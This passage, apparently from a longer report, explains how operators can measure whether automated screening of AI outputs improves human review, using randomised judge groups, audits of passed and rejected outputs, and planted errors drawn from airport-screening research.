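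Lykouris and Weng propose sending some posts to human reviewers to collect labels, even when the immediate benefit of a review wouldn't justify it. In simulations based on online comments, their algorithm made substantially fewer errors than existing practice. However, they assume that reviewers always judge posts correctly, so their model leaves out reviewer mistakes, which matter a lot in staged review.

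Community Notes can measure some of what its AI filter misses because people may write a note on any post. The largest feed contained 73.4% of the posts on which people wrote notes rated helpful. The Community Writer's first filter reduced that share to 55.8%, discarding about a quarter of such posts in the feed. Miller and colleagues also train the filter on posts it would have skipped, using notes from all writers as labels.

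These labels are incomplete, however. A post without a helpful note counts as a failure even if nobody tried to write one or too few people rated it. Raters also never saw the drafts rejected on roughly 68,000 posts in that feed, so nobody knows how many would have been helpful. An operator can estimate such losses by having people audit a sample of the rejected outputs.

Agarwaal and colleagues show that screening can miss many problems without anyone noticing. If reviewers had been asked about an advertisement's script only when the script gatekeeper flagged it, they would not have been asked in 60 of the 88 reviews in which someone marked a script problem. The company could count these misses only because it asked the question in every review.

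### What carries over to judging AI outputs

Screening AI outputs has the same problems of too few reviewers and missing labels. If a gatekeeper blocks an AI draft or passes it without human review, the draft gets no human label, like a post that a moderation classifier never sends to a person. Training the gatekeeper only on the outputs people reviewed will reinforce its blind spots.

The missing-label problem may be worse for AI outputs. People can complain when a platform removes their posts, and readers can report harmful posts that stay up, so the platform can learn about its classifier's mistakes. A blocked AI draft has no author to complain, and a flawed letter or summary that gets through may have only one reader.

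Wrongly rejecting an AI output usually does less harm than wrongly removing a post, unless good outputs are rare. Removing a post silences a person, but an AI can often redraft a rejected letter. Problems with AI outputs are also easier to correct at the source, because a developer has more direct control over a model than a platform has over its users. If reviewers find that a model keeps inventing product features, its developer can change the model or its instructions.

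Community Notes has another protection that most staged review lacks. At least ten people usually rate a note before it appears, and raters with different viewpoints must agree, whereas a doctor or developer generally decides alone. But this requirement protects mainly against political bias, and would do little against a technical error that every rater overlooks.

The two settings also differ in what happens when reviewers make little effort. On Community Notes, a note with too few ratings stays hidden, so the misleading post goes uncorrected, and readers may take the missing note as reassurance, much as in the implied truth effect. When a doctor skims an AI-written letter and sends it, any errors go out with it. Success on Community Notes is therefore weak evidence that screening will work in systems where approval takes a single click.

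## How can an operator measure whether screening helps?

An operator can measure whether screening helps by comparing final decisions made with and without it. A gatekeeper's accuracy on a benchmark isn't enough, because it doesn't show which flaws the judge would have caught anyway or how the judge behaves once a gatekeeper is in place. In the earlier example of 1,000 letters, a gatekeeper with a catch rate of 40% could stop all 30 flaws that the judge would have accepted, or none of them.

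The two most important counts are the flawed outputs that the judge accepted and the sound outputs that the gatekeeper or the judge rejected. The operator should calculate both per 1,000 outputs that the AI produced, not per 1,000 that reached the judge. Otherwise a gatekeeper that discards a lot of good work can look better than it is. Reviewing time is also worth recording, since saving it may be the main benefit of screening.

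### Comparing three groups

Suppose an operator randomly assigns judges to three groups. The first receives unscreened letters. The second and third receive screened letters, but only the third is told about the screening. The table uses the gatekeeper described earlier and invented catch rates for the judges.

| Group | Flawed letters that reach the judge | Judge's catch rate | Flawed letters accepted | Sound letters the gatekeeper stops |
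|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unscreened | 100 | 70% | 30 | 0 |
| Screened without notice | 60 | 60% | 24 | 45 |
| Screened with notice | 60 | 50% | 30 | 45 |

The difference between the unscreened group and the group screened without notice measures the effect of the changed outputs alone. Here, screening leads to 6 fewer accepted flaws, but 45 sound letters are lost. The difference between the groups screened with and without notice measures the effect of the judges' change in behaviour, which adds 6 accepted flaws. An operator who compared only the unscreened group with the group given notice would see no improvement and might buy a better gatekeeper, even though the problem was that the judges relaxed.

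Lijo's experiment on an AI reviewer isolated the effect of notice this way, changing only the error rate stated in the prompt. When the prompt understated the rate tenfold, the reviewer averaged 7.2 fewer lookups per draft, out of a possible nine.

This separation is less reliable with human judges, because those who receive no notice may still realise that flaws have become rarer and start missing more of them, as in the low-prevalence effect. The operator can check for this by running the gatekeeper on the unscreened letters too, without acting on its verdicts. In the example, the gatekeeper would have stopped 6 of the 30 flawed letters that the unscreened group accepted, so the group screened without notice should accept 24 if its judges work exactly as before. If it accepts more, its judges have probably reacted to the change in the letters.

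The comparison also needs a reliable way to tell which letters were flawed. Specialists should decide this without knowing which group a letter came from. They may have a lot to read, because an operator would need about 11,400 letters per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 24 and 30 accepted flaws per 1,000 letters. The operator would need more if judges differ greatly in skill.

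### Why the operator should randomise judges, not letters

A simpler design gives each judge a random mixture of screened and unscreened letters, but habits formed on the screened letters can carry over to the unscreened ones. The judge also gets less used to screening than someone who has it all the time. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, show mathematically that randomising case by case gives a biased estimate if outcomes steadily improve or worsen as people receive more help. Of the 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance they reviewed, only 51 dealt with changes in behaviour over repeated use.

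Screening has an immediate effect, which appears the first time a person receives it, and a habituation effect, which comes from having received it before. Suppose that in the sixth month of a trial, judges who have never had screening accept 30 flawed letters per 1,000, judges who have just started with it accept 18, and judges who have had it throughout accept 27. The immediate effect is 12 fewer flawed letters accepted per 1,000, but habituation cancels 9 of those 12, which a one-week pilot would have missed.

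To measure both effects, Wang and Baiocchi propose that some judges always have assistance, some never have it, and others start or stop using it at different times. Judges who stop show whether people have become worse at working alone. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) cites a study in which doctors performing colonoscopies without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4% of procedures before their hospitals introduced AI and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so lost skill may not be the only cause. Staggered starts and stops would give better evidence, but they leave fewer judges for measuring the overall effect. A small organisation may have to settle for comparing judges who always have screening with judges who never do.

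### When an unscreened group would be unsafe

If people already review AI outputs without a gatekeeper, an unscreened group just continues current practice. Such a group is hard to justify when a flaw could cause serious harm, the gatekeeper is known to catch such flaws, and nobody checks the output after the judge. For example, a hospital shouldn't remove a working check on drug doses to find out how many wrong doses its doctors would miss.

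One solution is to move the protection to after the judge's decision. The gatekeeper checks each output without blocking it or alerting the judge. If the judge accepts an output that the gatekeeper would have stopped, a specialist examines it before anyone uses it. The operator still counts the judge's original decision. This works only if the judges don't rely on the later check.

Another solution is to use prepared cases whose flaws are already known. Gan and Gan recommend testing people without the automated checker, people with it, and the checker alone, on new cases of the same kind. They summarise each result as

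d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false-rejection rate)

where z converts a percentage into standard deviations on a bell curve. In their model, the checker's own d′² should equal the amount by which it raises people's d′². In an invented illustration with 5% false rejections, people catch 50% of errors alone and 91.1% with the checker. Their d′² rises from 2.71 to 8.96, a gain of 6.25. If the checker alone scored much more than 6.25, people would be failing to use some of its evidence, or the checker would mostly be finding what they find themselves.

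Such tests need many sound cases as well as flawed ones. With 100 of each, the standard error of d′ in this illustration is about 0.25, so people's true catch rate at 5% false rejections could be from about 31% to 69%. Increasing the number of sound cases to 400 reduces the standard error to 0.16.

### Auditing what passes and what the gatekeeper rejects

After the trial, the operator can keep checking the system with regular audits. Suppose a specialist examines 300 randomly chosen outputs that the gatekeeper passed and finds no flaws. The 95% upper limit on the flaw rate is then about 1%, because if the true rate were p, the chance of finding no flaws would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is 0.99%. A single flaw among the 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%. With no flaws in n outputs, the limit is roughly 3/n, so showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean outputs.

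The calculation assumes the specialist notices every flaw. If the specialist catches only 80%, the limit after 300 apparently clean outputs is about 1.2%. Even a limit of 1% may be too high for a busy service, since up to 100 in every 10,000 letters could still be flawed.

An audit of passed outputs can't show how many sound outputs the gatekeeper rejects. In the letters example, 6.6% of the passed letters are flawed. The operator would see the same figure if the AI made errors in 6.6% of all its letters and the gatekeeper rejected 85 letters at random. About 79 of those 85 would be sound, and the screening would not lower the error rate.

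The rejected outputs need their own sample because they are usually a small part of the total, and a random sample of all outputs would contain few of them. Suppose the gatekeeper handles 10,000 letters, passes 9,150 and rejects 850, and a specialist examines 300 from each group.

| Pile | Letters | Flawed letters in the sample of 300 | Estimated flawed letters in the pile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | 9,150 | 20 | 610 |
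| Rejected | 850 | 141 | 400 |

The estimated catch rate is 400 out of 1,010, or about 40%. An operator who just added the two samples together would find 141 of 161 flaws in the rejected pile and put the catch rate at 88%. The gatekeeper also rejected an estimated 450 sound letters, or 5% of all sound letters.

The specialist should receive passed and rejected letters in random order, without the gatekeeper's verdicts. A specialist who knows that a letter was rejected may look harder for a fault, or agree too readily with the one the gatekeeper named. The operator also needs to audit the judge's decisions, because the flaw rate among passed letters doesn't show how many flaws the judge then accepted.

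### Planted errors

When real flaws are rare, an operator can measure a judge's catch rate much faster by planting known ones. Telling a 50% catch rate from a 60% one would take about 380 planted flaws per group, instead of the 11,400 letters in the trial above. To test the whole process, the operator can plant flaws before the gatekeeper. To test only the judge, the operator can plant them after the gatekeeper, and the best choices are flaws the gatekeeper has already missed, because those are the kind the judge will face.

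Airports have for years tested screeners with threat image projection, which adds stored X-ray pictures of guns, knives or bombs to the images of passengers' bags. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) explains that the system usually plants a threat in 1% to 4% of images and, when a screener reports a suspicious item, immediately reveals whether it was planted. If it was, the screener examines the bag again without it. Planted errors in AI outputs need a similar safeguard so that none reaches a patient or customer.

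The researchers analysed about 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They compared the results with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through security. Screeners who caught more planted images also did better in the covert tests. However, the screeners caught 79% of the real items, a lower rate than for planted images. Planted errors can therefore show which judges are more reliable, or whether a judge is improving, but a judge's score on them may overstate how many real flaws that judge catches.

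Scores for individuals also need a lot of data. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 planted images per screener were enough for a rough comparison, as long as screeners caught fewer than 90% of them. Decisions with consequences for an individual, such as compulsory retraining, need about twice as many. If 2% of AI drafts contained a planted error, a doctor who reviews 50 drafts a day would take 100 working days to see 100 planted errors.

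It is less clear that planted errors keep people attentive. In theory they should, because they make targets less rare and give people feedback. But the security research centre CASRA (2018) describes a study in which airport screeners became worse at detecting planted images after ten minutes when the workload was high. By contrast, *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* mentions a study of 16 radar operators whose performance did not decline while simulated data were mixed into live air traffic. In *Why stop after 20 minutes?*, airport screeners kept up their performance through an hour of simulated work. None of these results shows how attentive the same people would have been without planted targets.

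Planting many more targets may just make people readier to report one. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, students searched simulated mammograms for tumours. One method had two people read each image. The other used one reader and added enough fake tumours, which readers were told about, to raise the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. With the added tumours, readers probably found more of the original ones, but their false alarms nearly tripled and they were no better at telling tumours from harmless spots.

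The planted errors must also resemble the flaws that matter. The same paper describes an experiment in which a water bottle appeared in 44% of baggage images, but people still missed just as many of the rare guns. Planting spelling mistakes in clinical notes is therefore unlikely to keep a doctor looking for allergies that the notes leave out. Gan and Gan add that planted errors only measure how well people detect the kinds of error planted, and that the operator must also count false alarms.

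### Planted errors that are easy to recognise

A judge who learns to recognise planted errors may start looking for signs of planting instead of real flaws. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) had 51 screeners rate 600 airport X-ray images containing planted threats. The screeners judged 34% of the images unrealistic. In some, a bomb seemed to pass through the solid heel of a shoe. In others, a gun lay on top of a purse, where no attacker would hide it. Images were judged unrealistic in 65% of cases when the threat lay among loose items in a tray, but in only 8% when it was inside a bag.

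The effect on scores seems to be small. *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025), which reports a later experiment with 83 screeners, estimated that they missed badly aligned threats 6.5 percentage points less often than well-aligned ones. Only about one image in six had this fault, so correcting it would raise the overall miss rate from 11.7% to 12.8%. Threats that seemed to pass through other objects were not measurably easier to find.

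Familiarity with the planted images can cause the same problem. Screeners in the four-year study caught more of these images over time, perhaps because they had improved, or perhaps because they had seen the same images before. The immediate feedback is also risky because a screener who learns that a suspicious item was not planted may wrongly conclude that the bag is safe.

Realistic errors for testing AI reviewers are also difficult to make. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes a test with 100 errors planted in psychology papers. The first set was so easy that AI models soon found nearly all the errors. To make harder ones, the researchers had to delete text as well as insert mistakes, which fits earlier evidence that omissions are difficult to catch.

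### What decides which outputs people see

If a score decides which outputs go to people, the operator has to test that procedure separately. *Beyond accuracy* (Yorke, 2026) shows how much can depend on this procedure. Yorke had GPT-4o sort 1,200 questions to the British prime minister into 21 policy topics and compared its answers with human coders' labels. She used eight reasonable configurations, which differed in details such as whether the prompt included examples or asked for step-by-step reasoning.

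The configurations were about equally accurate, at 68.2% to 70.3%. Yorke then applied the same rule to each, flagging for human review any answer with a score below 0.99. The share of answers flagged ranged from 0.9% to 41.0%.

| | Default configuration | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all questions | 69.6% | 68.5% |
| Flagged for review | 36.0% | 0.9% |
| Accuracy on unflagged questions | 83.6% | 68.7% |
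| Wrong answers that reviewers would see (calculated) | about 239 of 365 | about 6 of 378 |

An operator who knew only that the two systems were about 69% accurate and sent uncertain answers to people could not tell that reviewers of one system would see almost none of its errors.

A rule that sent people only the questions on which the eight configurations disagreed would miss 191 questions where all eight gave the same answer but the human coders had chosen another topic. Leaving out the disputed questions also raised the default configuration's measured accuracy from 69.6% to 79.0%, although none of its answers had changed.

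The study covers one task and one model. The review was hypothetical and Yorke observed no reviewers, so the results can't show whether people would have corrected the errors they saw. Some of the human labels are also debatable, such as the one for a question about a women's refuge in financial trouble, which could reasonably count as either crime or social welfare. The most important limitation is that when the model reasoned before answering, the procedure could read the score from a point before the final answer, so a high score didn't necessarily mean that the model was confident in that answer. The 0.9% figure may therefore be low because of how the score was extracted, but an operator could make the same mistake without noticing.

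Yorke also examined 37 British and EU documents on the use of AI by public bodies. They call for testing and human oversight, and some British guidance recommends sending uncertain outputs to trained reviewers, but they leave organisations to work out whether their score identifies the outputs that need review. Auditing a sample of unflagged outputs would have exposed the problem here. With step-by-step reasoning, about 94 of 300 randomly chosen unflagged answers would have disagreed with the human coders.
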